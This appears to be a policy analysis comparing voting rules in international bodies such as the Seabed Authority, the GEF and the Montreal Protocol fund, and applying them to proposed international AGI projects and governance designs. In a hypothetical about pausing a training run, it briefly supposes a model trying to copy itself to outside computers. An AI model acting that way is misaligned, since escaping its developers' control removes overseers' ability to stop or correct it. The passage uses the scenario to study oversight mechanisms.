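Intelsat's 40% limit cut the votes of its largest member. A double majority leaves the votes as they are and adds a second count, so a decision needs, for example, both a majority of votes weighted by contribution and a majority of members. Suppose ten rich countries pay 90% of a fund's budget and ninety poor ones pay the rest. The rich countries could ignore the poor ones if votes were proportional to contributions, and the poor countries could spend the rich countries' money without their consent if each country had one vote. Under a double majority, either group can block a decision if its members vote together, but it needs support from the other group to pass one. The ten rich countries need at least 41 poor ones to reach 51 members, and the ninety poor countries need rich ones that pay more than another 40% of the budget.

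### Votes by country and by contribution

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for environmental projects in developing countries, started as a pilot programme in the World Bank. Donors were used to the Bank's practice of weighting votes by money, while developing countries wanted one vote each, as in the UN General Assembly. The Instrument that founded the permanent body in 1994 combines the two systems. A Council of 32 members, half of them from developing countries, tries to reach consensus. If it can't, a decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries, and those countries must also have paid 60% of all contributions.

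With 186 countries taking part, 112 must vote in favour, so 75 can block a decision. Donors who have together paid more than 40% of the total can also block it. No single government has paid that much, so even the United States needs other large donors to stop a decision.

Bangladesh shares a Council seat with India here too, but the member who holds the seat may cast each country's vote separately, so Bangladesh can vote differently from India, which it can't do at the IMF. The vote weighted by contributions counts everything a country has paid since the start, so a donor that stops paying keeps most of its weight for years, and a late donor takes years to build any. An AI fund with the same rule would favour early contributors, even if India later became one of the main ones.

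The Council can't force anyone to contribute. Donors decide how much to give in separate talks every four years, and they attach conditions. In 2002 they asked for a formula to divide the money among countries, which the United States had pushed for and many developing countries disliked. The Council adopted one in 2005. Developing countries had enough votes to refuse, but the next round of donations was coming up. Neither side can easily change the voting rule, because the Global Environment Facility's *Amendments to the Instrument* requires consensus among all participants for any change.

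### Equal seats for developed and developing countries

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its original text let a two-thirds majority tighten the limits on a chemical if the countries in favour also accounted for at least half of the members' consumption. This resembled weighting votes on AI by compute, since the countries that used the most had the most control. In 1990 the members replaced the consumption test. A decision now needs two thirds of all votes, a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the developed ones. It binds even the countries that voted against it.

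The same 1990 deal created the Multilateral Fund, through which developed countries pay developing ones for the extra cost of giving up the chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its Executive Committee. If consensus fails, the Committee uses the same three-part test. With all fourteen members voting, it works like this:

| Developing countries in favour | Developed countries in favour | Result |
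|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | Fails, because most developed countries are against |
| 3 | 7 | Fails, because most developing countries are against |
| 4 | 5 | Fails, because nine votes are fewer than two thirds |
| 4 | 6 | Passes |

Four members of either group can block a decision, and so can any five members across the two.

Developing countries got half the seats on a fund to which they pay almost nothing. They had a strong bargaining position because China and India could make the chemicals themselves and stayed out of the Protocol until the Fund existed. If they had kept expanding production, they could have offset much of the developed countries' cuts. Few non-frontier states could make a similar threat with AI.

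### The seabed treaty of 1982

Potato-sized lumps of metal ore called nodules lie on the deep ocean floor and contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. In the 1970s, only a few industrial countries had companies that hoped to mine them. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea nevertheless put the seabed beyond national waters under the International Seabed Authority, in which all members vote. This is the closest test so far of giving states power over other states that have a technology they lack.

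The 1982 terms were demanding:

- A company that wanted to mine had to propose two sites of equal value. The Authority would keep one for developing countries or for its own mining company, the Enterprise.
- The company had to sell its technology to the Enterprise if the Enterprise couldn't buy it elsewhere.
- Member states had to finance the Enterprise's first mine through loans and guarantees.
- A production ceiling protected countries that mined the same metals on land.
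- Some years after mining began, three quarters of the members could change the system and bind the rest.

A Council of 36 states would run the Authority, with one vote each. Depending on the subject, a decision would need a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus. The treaty reserved four seats for large consumers of the metals and four for the largest investors in seabed mining. Those eight states couldn't block even a three-quarters decision by themselves, since blocking one took ten votes.

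President Reagan set out his conditions in January 1982. He wanted a say that reflected each country's interests and payments, an end to compulsory technology sales, and no amendments without American consent. The conference adopted the treaty that April by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, and in July Reagan announced that it would not sign. Britain and West Germany didn't sign either. American companies had an alternative, because the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 already allowed the US government to license them itself.

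### The bargain of 1994

Developing countries had won the vote, but the countries with the money and the ships had not joined. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified the treaty, nearly all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The treaty was due to take effect that November. The Authority would have had to finance a mining company, and hardly any of its members could have paid for it.

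The UN Secretary-General started talks in 1990 to bring in the industrial states. Those talks led to the UN General Assembly's *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* (1994), which overrides the 1982 text wherever the two conflict. It removed the production ceiling, the compulsory technology sales, the duty to finance the Enterprise, and the power of three quarters of the members to impose a new system. It kept the Council at 36 seats but grouped members into four chambers.

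| Chamber | Members | Votes that block an ordinary decision |
|---|---|---|
| Large consumers or importers of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Largest investors in seabed mining | 4 | 3 |
| Major exporters of the metals | 4 | 3 |
| Developing countries | 6 for special interests, such as island and landlocked states, plus those elected to represent regions | More than half |

If the Council can't reach consensus, an ordinary decision needs two thirds of the votes, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. Three investors can therefore block a decision the other 33 members want. The developing countries can do the same through their own chamber. Developed countries that hold regional seats belong to no chamber, so they have only their ordinary votes.

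Voting by chambers originated in a 1970 proposal by the Nixon administration, according to UNCLOS Debate. The Agreement also reserves a consumer seat for the country that had the largest economy when the treaty took effect, so the United States keeps that seat even if another economy overtakes it. To block a decision, it would need two of the other three consumers to vote with it.

As a further safeguard, the Council and the all-member Assembly can make financial decisions only on the recommendation of a Finance Committee. The committee decides by consensus, and the five largest contributors have guaranteed seats until the Authority can fund itself, so each of them can block a budget alone. The legal scholar Rüdiger Wolfrum (1995) notes that many questions need two of the Authority's organs, one to propose and the other to decide, and that the Agreement greatly strengthened this arrangement.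 Poor countries with a majority in the Assembly can send a proposal back to the Council but can't write their own.

### Stopping a rule and stopping a mine

The chambers work differently when a company applies to explore or mine. A Legal and Technical Commission of experts first examines the plan and decides by simple majority whether to recommend approval. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of its members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. If the Council doesn't decide within 60 days, the plan normally goes ahead.

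The investors need three of the four votes in their chamber to stop an ordinary decision, but only two to save a mining plan, because a two-two split is not a majority for rejection. Two investors could save a plan even if the other 34 members voted to reject it. The developing countries' chamber can also save a plan, but it can't reject one without the other chambers. The 1982 text protected recommended plans even more strongly, because it required consensus to reject them.

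This makes the expert commission very important, because without its recommendation a plan needs an ordinary Council decision, which three investors, three exporters or most of the developing countries can block. An AI body that let experts recommend training runs in this way would settle many disputes when it chose the experts.

The mining code, which would set the rules for actual mining, faces a stricter test. The 1994 Agreement kept the consensus requirement for it, so any of the 36 Council members can hold it up with a formal objection. (The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft AI treaty also has a consensus rule.) Work on the code began in 2000. The Council finished a line-by-line reading of its 107 draft regulations in July 2025 (Bottollier-Depois, *New deep sea mining rules lack consensus despite US pressure*, 2025). Talks will continue into 2027, and the Authority has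 not yet authorised any mining (Research Institute for Sustainability, *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?*, 2026).

The drafters foresaw delay, so a state whose company intends to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the plan. Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, made this request in 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company. The Council missed the July 2023 deadline. A few months earlier, members had left a meeting without settling whether mining could begin once the deadline passed (PINA's *Deep-sea mining meeting closes without resolving whether mining can start in July* (2023)).

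Lawyers disagree about whether the clause obliges the Council to approve the application or only to consider it. Opponents of mining have reason to avoid testing the clause, because their power to block would lose most of its value if an application were approved by default once the deadline passed.

### The United States stays out, then goes alone

The 1994 changes won over nearly every industrial country except the United States. Germany, Japan, France, Britain and Russia all joined within three years. The Clinton administration signed the Agreement and sent it to the Senate with the treaty, and the United States took part in the Authority as a provisional member until 1998. But the Senate has never voted on either. Ratification needs two thirds of the senators voting, so 34 of the 100 can block it, and in 2012, 34 declared their opposition.

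By then the objections went well beyond voting. Senators disliked an international body collecting royalties from American companies, and some distrusted any such body in principle. The seabed case is therefore mixed evidence on whether a better voting rule can bring in a leading state. Voting by chambers and the removal of financial duties satisfied an American president and most of the other states with mining companies, but not a third of the Senate, which is enough to block a treaty.

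In April 2025 President Trump ordered US agencies to speed up permits for deep-sea mining, including in international waters, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). The agencies can use the 1980 law to do this because the United States never joined the treaty, though it has generally treated the rest of the text as customary law (Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026)).

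The Metals Company quickly applied to mine about 25,000 square kilometres of the Pacific floor. It later raised the area to 65,000, roughly twice the size of Belgium (Canadian Mining Journal's *TMC scores regulatory win in race to mine Pacific seafloor*). In November 2026 it expected a decision on its licence and permit by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). Conservation groups have sued over an exploration application, alleging that the US agency published none of the relevant studies (Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026)).

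The Authority has little power over the United States, but it has contracts with two Metals Company subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. It opened an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, largely because of the company's American applications, as A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026) explains. The subsidiaries went to the treaty's court, which in July 2026 unanimously ordered the Authority to respect due process while the case continues, according to the company's press release, *TMC Welcomes Unanimous Decisions by International Tribunal* (2026). The company is relying on the treaty's court to protect its existing contracts while it seeks a permit outside the treaty.

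At their July 2026 meetings, members still unanimously supported the Authority's exclusive right to regulate mining on the international seabed, though they disagreed about whether mining should go ahead (IISD's *Complexity and Controversy Dominate Talks on Deep Seabed Exploitation Rules*). They also have some practical leverage. The Metals Company uses a mining ship owned by Allseas, a firm based in Switzerland, and plans to process its first ore in Japan. If Switzerland and Japan, which are both members, stopped their companies from helping, the American permit would be much harder to use.

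### Rare votes and slow decisions

Formal votes are rare in all three bodies. The GEF Council and the Multilateral Fund's committee appear never to have needed one on a substantive question, and the Seabed Authority's Council works almost entirely by consensus. The Authority's Assembly voted in 2024, when it replaced the Secretary-General by 79 votes to 34. As at Intelsat, the voting rules still affect the bargaining, but with so few votes it is hard to tell how the rules would work in a crisis, when one side might insist on voting.

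Disagreement has mostly caused delays. In 2016 the members of the Montreal Protocol gave the Fund's committee two years to write guidelines for paying countries to cut HFCs, a group of gases that warm the climate. The committee missed the deadline by years and had to approve early projects before it had agreed on all the terms. This was a nuisance, but countries could keep cutting other chemicals in the meantime.

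The harm done by 26 years without a mining code is harder to judge. The Authority has issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors (Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026)), and The Metals Company's two subsidiaries say they have spent hundreds of millions of dollars. But more than 45 countries now want a moratorium, according to the environmental group WWF in blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026). For them, the delay has protected an ecosystem that scientists barely understand. It also gave the company and the US government a reason to bypass the Authority. If American mining begins, members that used the delay to prevent mining will have lost their say over the first mine.

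### A two-group rule for frontier AI

An AI body with twenty members could put the United States and China in one group and the other eighteen, including India, the Netherlands and Chad, in a second. A decision would need a majority in each group. Since a majority of two is two, both frontier states would have to agree, along with at least ten of the others. MacAskill's joint AGI project would likewise count founding members as well as votes.

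This rule lets the eighteen non-frontier states block decisions as a group but gives each of them little individual voting power. On the Penrose-Banzhaf index, each frontier state is decisive about 20% of the time and each of the others less than 5%. If all twenty voted as a single body and eleven votes were enough, each state would be decisive about 18% of the time. Under the two-majority rule, Chad would give up most of that individual power in return for a guarantee that the frontier states can't decide without the other group.

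The wording of the frontier group's majority rule also matters. The Multilateral Fund requires a majority in favour, which would give the United States and China a veto each if they were the group's only two members. The seabed chambers block a decision only when a majority is against it, so under that wording one of the two states could not block alone. China and the smaller states could then halt an American training run, and the United States would probably refuse to join.

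Suppose the body requires a majority in favour in each group. If inspectors report that a model in training in California has tried to copy itself to outside computers, the members may have to vote on whether to pause the run and later on whether to lift the pause. The United States alone, China alone, or any nine of the other members together can block either proposal.

| Decision | If the vote fails | When a block protects people | When a block endangers them |
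|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the run | Training continues | The report was a false alarm, and hospitals need the finished model to fend off a wave of cyberattacks | The report was right |
| Lift the pause | Training stays stopped | The fault is still there | The company has fixed the fault, and hospitals need the model |

In the vote on pausing, the run would continue if the United States refused, even if China and all eighteen other members were in favour. The smaller states' power to block doesn't help the cautious ones among them, who want a pause. It could even hurt them, because nine governments friendly to the company could defeat a pause that both frontier states supported, although the United States could still stop the run under its own law.

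Once a pause is in force, the same nine votes are enough for cautious governments to keep the run stopped, even if the United States, China and the other nine want it to restart. This could prevent a disaster, but it could also leave hospitals without a useful defence, or let nine governments refuse to lift the pause until they get debt relief. China alone could also keep an American model paused for as long as it liked, perhaps to give its own companies time to catch up.

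Non-frontier states would therefore gain little from this rule unless a pause could begin without a double majority. The charter could let inspectors order one immediately. For the first ninety days, the run would stay stopped unless majorities in both groups voted to lift the pause. After that, it would restart unless a majority in either group voted to keep it stopped. Nine of the smaller states could therefore delay a restart until the ninety days ended, and ten could block it indefinitely. China could keep an American run paused for ninety days, but it would need the support of the United States or ten of the smaller states to extend the pause.

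The frontier states would probably want to choose the inspectors in return. If they did, they could prevent a pause from starting, and the other members' votes on lifting one would have no effect. The smaller states should insist that appointing inspectors also require a majority in both groups, and that the existing inspectors stay in office until the groups agree on new ones.

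## Votes in a joint project to build AGI

William MacAskill's proposed AGI project would also use two counts, one of votes and one of founding members, but only for its most important decisions. The United States would make all other decisions alone. Forethought published the design in January 2026 as unfinished work, and MacAskill expects many of its details to be wrong. It is still more useful to a negotiator than most proposals for a joint project, which offer members influence without specifying who votes on what.

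### How the design divides the shares

Members would invest in the project, hire one or more companies to build AGI, and agree not to train frontier models elsewhere without permission. Each member's voting power would depend on its shares in the project.

| Shareholder | Shares | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) | 15% together | Yes |
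| Countries in good standing | 10%, half in equal parts and half by population | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23%, sold in stages | Countries only, not companies or individuals |

A country is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 calculations without permission, and has not attacked a member, for example by hacking. It gets its part of the 10% free. These free shares would seem to carry votes, because votes follow shares. But the draft treaty in the appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit members get beyond what countries in good standing receive, which suggests that the free shares don't carry votes.

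Even if every UN member outside the founding group qualified, India would get only about 1% of the votes and Chad about 0.04%, a smaller share than Chad has at the IMF.

### What the United States could decide alone

Most decisions need more than half the votes. The United States has 52%, so it can pass or block any of these decisions alone. Every other member has a power index of zero over these decisions, as members other than the United States did over ordinary decisions in Intelsat's early years.

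MacAskill defends the American majority as realistic and says it would speed up decisions. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the design, he assumes that the United States would refuse a smaller share. That assumption is plausible but untested. With 49% of the votes, the United States would give up very little, because it would need only one ally with slightly more than 1% to form a majority. But it would need that ally's support, and the ally could ask for something in return.

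Some of the "ordinary" decisions would be very important. MacAskill's lists of major decisions don't include starting or pausing a training run. He considers the ability to pause for a few months, while AI systems are rapidly improving AI, one of the main benefits of a joint project. Under his voting rule, the United States would decide whether to pause.

The draft treaty also requires members to get the project's approval before they train a model above the 10^27 limit, and lets the project change the limit. Neither power is on the list of major decisions. The United States could therefore approve an American company's training run and refuse a German one, even if all the other members objected. Germany would give up its right to build frontier AI without gaining a vote that could restore it.

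The draft offers one safeguard. AI development must follow a responsible scaling policy, which sets precautions that become stricter as models become more capable. Adopting the policy takes two thirds of the votes, so if it required a training run to stop when tests found a particular danger, the United States couldn't cancel that requirement alone. But the draft doesn't specify who evaluates the test results, and if a simple majority appoints the evaluators, the United States will choose them.

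### The major decisions

MacAskill's main proposal lists three kinds of major decision: the values and aims that developers train into the models, the release of model weights, and deployment. The draft treaty lists nine but doesn't specify what happens in a deadlock, so the right-hand column below gives the most natural reading.

| Major decision | If no proposal gets two thirds |
|---|---|
| Which company develops the AGI | Work doesn't start, or the current company carries on |
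| Limits on the values and loyalties of the model | The model has no agreed limits |
| When to deploy a model | It stays undeployed |
| When to release a model's weights | They stay secret |
| Whether to hand intellectual property to a company | The project keeps it |
| Whether to exclude a willing applicant | The applicant joins |
| Whether a non-member is in good standing | Unclear |
| Amending the treaty | The old rules stay |
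| Enforcing the project's agreements | The breach goes unpunished |

The United States can block all nine decisions, because the other members can't reach two thirds without it. Blocking deployment or the release of weights is at least cautious, but the power to block enforcement would let the United States break the agreement and then block any penalty.

Limits on the model's values raise a similar problem. MacAskill wants them to prevent the model from being loyal to any one country or person. But if adopting the limits takes two thirds of the votes, the United States could block them and then start training without them. The founders should write a ban on such loyalty into the treaty, so that the United States would need other members' votes to remove it.

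Under the draft, all these arrangements are interim, and the members would agree on definitive ones within five years of developing AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner. The Netherlands might therefore have to wait until several years after AGI is developed to renegotiate its votes, and the United States could veto the new terms because they would count as an amendment.

### Reaching two thirds

If countries bought all the shares on offer and the free shares carried votes, the United States would have 52% of the votes and need another 14.7 percentage points to reach the two thirds required for a major decision. To block a major decision that the United States supports, the others would need more than 33.3 of their 48 points, or about 70%.

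| Members voting against the United States | Their votes | Can they block? |
|---|---|---|
| The eight other founders | 15% | No |
| All later buyers | 23% | No |
| All later buyers and all countries in good standing | 33% | No, by a third of a point |
| The eight other founders and all later buyers | 38% | Yes |

The United States and the other eight founders could therefore outvote the rest of the world combined. Non-founders such as India and Chad could not block anything without the support of at least one founder, even if they all voted together.

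The United States would need 31% of the other members' votes, about the same share as the 32% it needed on important matters in Intelsat in 1964. But Europe held most of the other votes in Intelsat and could block a decision if it stayed united. MacAskill's eight founders would hold less than a third of the non-US votes, too few to block one on their own. If China later bought 15 points, it could supply all the votes the United States lacked, and the two frontier states could settle every major decision between them.

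MacAskill's second count prevents this by also requiring two thirds of the nine founders to agree, so a decision needs six of them and any four can block it. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could do so together, and so could the four founders from the chip supply chain. If the founders split their 15 points equally, the Netherlands would need allies with more than 31 points to block a decision by weight, but only three other founders to block it by number.

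The draft treaty is supposed to spell out the same proposal in more detail, but it omits the founder rule and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. The omission may be an oversight. A Dutch negotiator working from that text should still notice it first, because without the rule the eight founders can't block anything by themselves.

The founder rule doesn't directly benefit India or Chad. Their best chance of influence comes when the founders are divided. If five of the eight support the United States and three oppose it, the United States has about 61% of the votes and still needs roughly 5 points from non-founders. India could offer its 1%, plus any votes it had bought, in exchange for a concession.

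### Shares without votes

These calculations assume that governments own all the shares, but the design lets companies buy some, and the last 23% go on sale in stages. The draft doesn't specify whether "two thirds" refers to all shares or only voting shares. If only voting shares count, each non-voting share increases the American percentage of the votes.

| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Extra points the United States needs for two thirds |
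|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0% | 14.7 of the others' 48 |
| All except the 10 for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 of the others' 38 |
| All except the 23 for later buyers | 67.5% | None |
| Only the founders' 67 | 77.6% | None |

The United States alone has two thirds of the votes once 22 points carry no votes. The project would start in that position, because nobody would yet have bought any of the 23 points. Unless the founder rule applied, the United States could then choose the company and set the limits on the model's values before any later buyer joined. This control could also become permanent. The draft treaty invites companies worth more than $1 trillion to join, and most of these are American. Companies would get no votes, so if the American ones bought 22 of the 23 points, the United States would control every major decision without paying for another share.

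Counting all shares gives almost the opposite result. If only the founders voted at the start, the United States and its eight partners would have 67 points between them, and a major decision would need 66.7. Any founder with more than a third of a point could then block a major decision alone. The treaty omits the phrase that would settle whether the eight partners start with no power over major decisions or nearly all of them start with a veto.

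MacAskill seems to intend neither result. A better rule would fix the American share of the votes at 52% and divide the votes on unsold and company-owned shares among the other governments. Intelsat did something similar with votes above its 40% limit.

### Who gets a seat on the board

A board of governors would run the project, with a seat for every country that has provided more than 1% of the investment. Countries in good standing would get their shares for free, so those shares would not count as investment. India would not get a seat for its 1% of the shares, nor would Chad for its 0.04%.

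If the eight founders split their 15% of the investment equally, each would provide about 2% and get a seat. If they split it by GDP, Germany would provide about 3.6% and New Zealand 0.2%. New Zealand would miss the threshold for a seat, and the Netherlands would be right on it. New Zealand could then count towards the two thirds of founders without having a seat at the meeting, unless the treaty gave all founders seats automatically.

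Every other country would have to buy a seat. MacAskill estimates that the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If members invested that much in total, a seat would cost more than $10 billion. India, China, France and the Gulf states could afford this, but it is about half of Chad's annual GDP. At most 25 later buyers could exceed the threshold.

The IMF and Intelsat both let small members share a seat, but MacAskill's design does not. The draft treaty invites "economic areas" to join, so Chad might try to buy shares with its neighbours, but the board rule mentions only countries. The same wording is a problem for Taiwan, which could join as "Chinese Taipei", because China would dispute that it is a country. Taiwan might also get its shares at a discount in return for providing chip factories, but the discount would reduce the investment that counts towards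 a seat.

If only the board's members can vote, most of the free shares have no influence, even if they formally carry votes. Small states should therefore ask for the right to appoint governors jointly, which the poorest members of Intelsat had.

### Influence without a voting rule

The founders in MacAskill's proposal are all American allies. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a project that every country could join, perhaps with the United States and China as its first champions. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Signatories would ban training runs in their own territory that exceed a set limit, and the project would distribute the benefits among them.

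The proposal promises that countries that a technology race would otherwise sideline "can meaningfully influence the direction of AI development", but it doesn't specify seats, voting weights or majorities. It does include a helpful default, under which the project would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and move on to stronger models only after proving these safe. If it couldn't prove this, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

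The value of this default to Chad depends on who decides that a model is safe, and the word "inclusive" doesn't specify who that is. If 190 members voted and approval took two thirds, any 64 of them could block approval. If a panel of scientists decided, Chad's influence would depend on whether it could help appoint the panel. If the United States and China decided between them, Chad would have no influence.

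Members would also give up more than under MacAskill's plan. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 calculations, a thousand times lower than MacAskill's and well below what OpenAI used for GPT-4 in 2023. Companies in several non-frontier states can exceed it, and France's Mistral almost certainly has. Those states would have a strong argument for votes in return, and they should make it before shutting down their own training runs.

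### Consultation and the right to leave

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western AI companies. He considers consensus, one vote per state, and IMF-style weighted voting, but thinks the US government would reject all three because they risk gridlock or the US being outvoted. He expects that the US government would make the decisions and that the project would notify and consult the allies.

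He does think the allies would have some influence. The project would have to act in ways that most of them could more or less accept, or they could withdraw. The strength of that threat depends on what they could take with them. The data centres would be in the United States, so a Dutch government that paid for one and then withdrew would leave it behind.

The Dutch would have more leverage over the next computing cluster. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot, then deciding on each new cluster and training run separately, about every one to two years. Allies could refuse to fund the next stage unless the United States accepted a condition such as a particular safety test. This is close to a real decision right, but allies would lose it if the United States could pay alone or if the cluster they had already funded produced AGI.

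Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as a model. Its partners belong to three tiers, which determine how much technology they receive, which contracts they can bid for and how soon they get aircraft. The programme's leader, the United States, removed Turkey in 2019 for buying Russian air defences, although Turkey had invested in the aircraft and made parts for it. An ally in an AI project should therefore ask for a treaty that states when the leader may expel it and what it would then get back.

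Belfield and MacAskill make similar predictions about American behaviour but draw different conclusions. If Belfield is right that the US won't accept being outvoted, the 52% of votes MacAskill proposes for it might be enough on ordinary decisions, but the founder rule probably wouldn't be acceptable. Belfield's partnership looks easier to achieve but gives the allies less.

### Projects without the frontier states

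Non-frontier states could avoid the problem by building their own project. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) calls for a partnership of "bridge powers", countries that have significant AI talent and resources but can't sustain frontier development alone. The members would hold all the votes. The blueprint recommends quick decisions, government oversight and independence for the managers, but leaves the voting rule to the founders.

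Those votes would matter most if the project could match American models. Abecassis and colleagues argue that it could, partly because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who now work for American companies and whom the project would have to persuade to leave. But in October 2025, tracked data centres in the United States had nearly fourteen times as much computing power as those in the other six G7 countries combined.

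A weaker model could still be worth having, because the US government could not cut the project's members off from it. The blueprint also suggests that members with different interests would find it hard to withhold a model from everybody else. But a majority could vote to withhold it from one member, so the treaty should guarantee every member access as a right that cannot be put to a vote.

"CERN for AI" proposals are named after the European physics laboratory, where each member state has one vote even though Germany pays about a fifth of the budget. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki et al., 2025) instead proposes a governing board where each member country would have a representative, but its votes would depend partly on how much it had invested. Major decisions would need a weighted supermajority. The institution would start with EU countries and close partners such as Britain,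 Switzerland and Canada, and would need €30–35 billion over its first three years.

The blueprint doesn't set the size of the majority or the exact voting weights. Suppose, for example, that 33 countries join (the EU's members, Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Britain, Switzerland and Canada) and pay in proportion to GDP, with half the votes split equally and half in proportion to payments. Germany would get roughly 10% of the votes and the Netherlands 4%. If major decisions needed two thirds of the votes, Germany, Britain, France and Italy would together have slightly too few to block one, but could do so with the Netherlands. No country could pass or block anything alone, so the Dutch would have far more power than they would over ordinary decisions in MacAskill's project.

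Two details of the blueprint could change that balance. A supermajority of the other members would have to approve each country's representative, so they could reject the person the Dutch government trusted most. The European Commission might also get a tie-breaking seat. That would hardly matter under weighted voting, where exact ties are rare, unless the EU's payments into the budget also earned the Commission votes.

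The board would choose the institution's director and approve major decisions on expanding programmes and releasing models, but wouldn't manage daily work. None of this exists yet. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's current initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

### Who decides in each design

| Design | Who can pass a decision | Who can block it | Who has no vote that counts |
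|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, ordinary decisions | The United States | The United States | Everybody else |
| MacAskill, major decisions with the founder rule | The United States and at least five other founders, with two thirds of the votes | The United States, any four founders, or members with over a third of the votes | Companies, and perhaps countries in good standing |
| MacAskill, major decisions in the draft treaty | The United States with up to 14.7 extra points, or alone if enough shares carry no votes | The United States, or others with over a third of the votes | The same |
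| MAGIC | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States | The United States | Allies and companies, which it consults |
| Bridge-power partnership | Members, by a rule they would choose | Depends on that rule | The United States and China, which are outside it |
| CERN for AI | Full members with a weighted supermajority | Full members with enough votes between them | Partial members |

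Under the founder rule, a few rich allies of the United States could block the project's most important decisions. No design that includes the United States and specifies a voting rule gives India comparable power, and Chad gets even less. Non-frontier states get the most control in designs whose projects might never reach the frontier.

### Can a project with many members keep secrets?

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, is the standard example of a spy who came in through an allied government. He passed secrets of the American atomic bomb project to the Soviet Union.

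Belfield also mentions Fuchs, but points out that several of the other atomic spies were American, so keeping the allies out would have removed one very damaging spy and left the others. Hausenloy and colleagues are too optimistic in citing the same bomb project as evidence that secrets can survive. About 130,000 people worked on it without the news reaching the public, but spies still passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

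The strength of the objection depends on who would otherwise build AGI. Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than an American government project but more secure than private companies, because governments can impose stricter vetting and physical protection. MacAskill makes a similar comparison. If private companies would otherwise build AGI, a joint project might make theft harder overall, even with eight more governments involved, provided that the companies' work moved into better-protected facilities.

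All these designs address the objection by limiting access. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban on training outside the project, but only a few take part in the most advanced research. Petropoulos and colleagues would give full members votes and access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would work on less sensitive research and use products over the internet. MacAskill would split the encrypted weights among the founders so that no single government could use them.

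Tiered access is sensible, but it doesn't justify tiered votes, since partial members could vote on general safety rules without seeing any model. Petropoulos and colleagues give partial members no such vote and let the full members decide who else can become a full member. The full members might refuse applicants to protect their own voting shares, while citing security as the reason. MacAskill's treaty is more open to new members because excluding a willing applicant takes two thirds of the votes, although the applicant would still need the money to join.

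Secrecy can weaken the votes of full members too. Under Belfield's plan, American security agencies would protect the data centres. He notes that many government facilities employ only citizens, and sometimes only people born in the country. If the same rule applied in a joint project, German and Japanese experts might never enter the building where the model was running. Their governments would then vote on deployment using test results that Americans had selected.

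A founder in MacAskill's project should therefore insist on having a few of its own security-cleared experts inside the data centre, with the right to run tests and report to its government. This would add perhaps a few dozen people to a project that employed thousands. If the United States still refused, four founders could block the deployment of every model until their experts were let in, but only if the treaty included the founder rule.

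## Votes bought as shares in AI companies

Governments can also get votes without a treaty by buying shares in the companies trying to build AGI. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), proposes a model in which one or more companies would build AGI, investors all over the world could buy their shares, and the country where a company is based would set the safety rules. Bostrom holds the idea tentatively, but wants people to be able to compare it with joint projects and nationalisation. It is easier to test than those because it is close to what already exists. State-owned investment funds hold shares in several frontier companies, and so far they have made a lot of money but gained almost no control.

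### What a foreign government would get

Bostrom's most detailed example is a single American company with publicly traded shares. The US government could help it get ahead, for instance by restricting its competitors' access to chips, and would promise not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. Other governments, including strategic rivals, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and would get a share of the profits and a vote.

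The influence of that vote depends on the share classes. Bostrom illustrates this with three. Class A shares have one vote each and anyone can buy them. Class B shares have ten votes and Class C shares have 1,000, and the company could restrict both to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. Class C would go to founders and other key parties.

Bostrom chose these numbers only as an example, but they show how easily holders of shares with extra votes can outvote investors who put in far more money. If one share in a thousand were Class C and the rest Class A, the Class C holders would have 1,000 votes against 999. A country that bought 20% of the Class A shares would have only 10% of the votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread both profits and votes widely, but company law doesn't require founders to do so.

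Shareholders also don't vote on most of what a company does. In an American company, they elect directors, approve mergers and changes to the charter, and vote on proposals that are often only advisory. The directors and their managers decide when to start a training run or release a model. A foreign government would therefore need to influence the board, either by helping to elect directors or by getting a seat of its own.

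### What sovereign funds have bought

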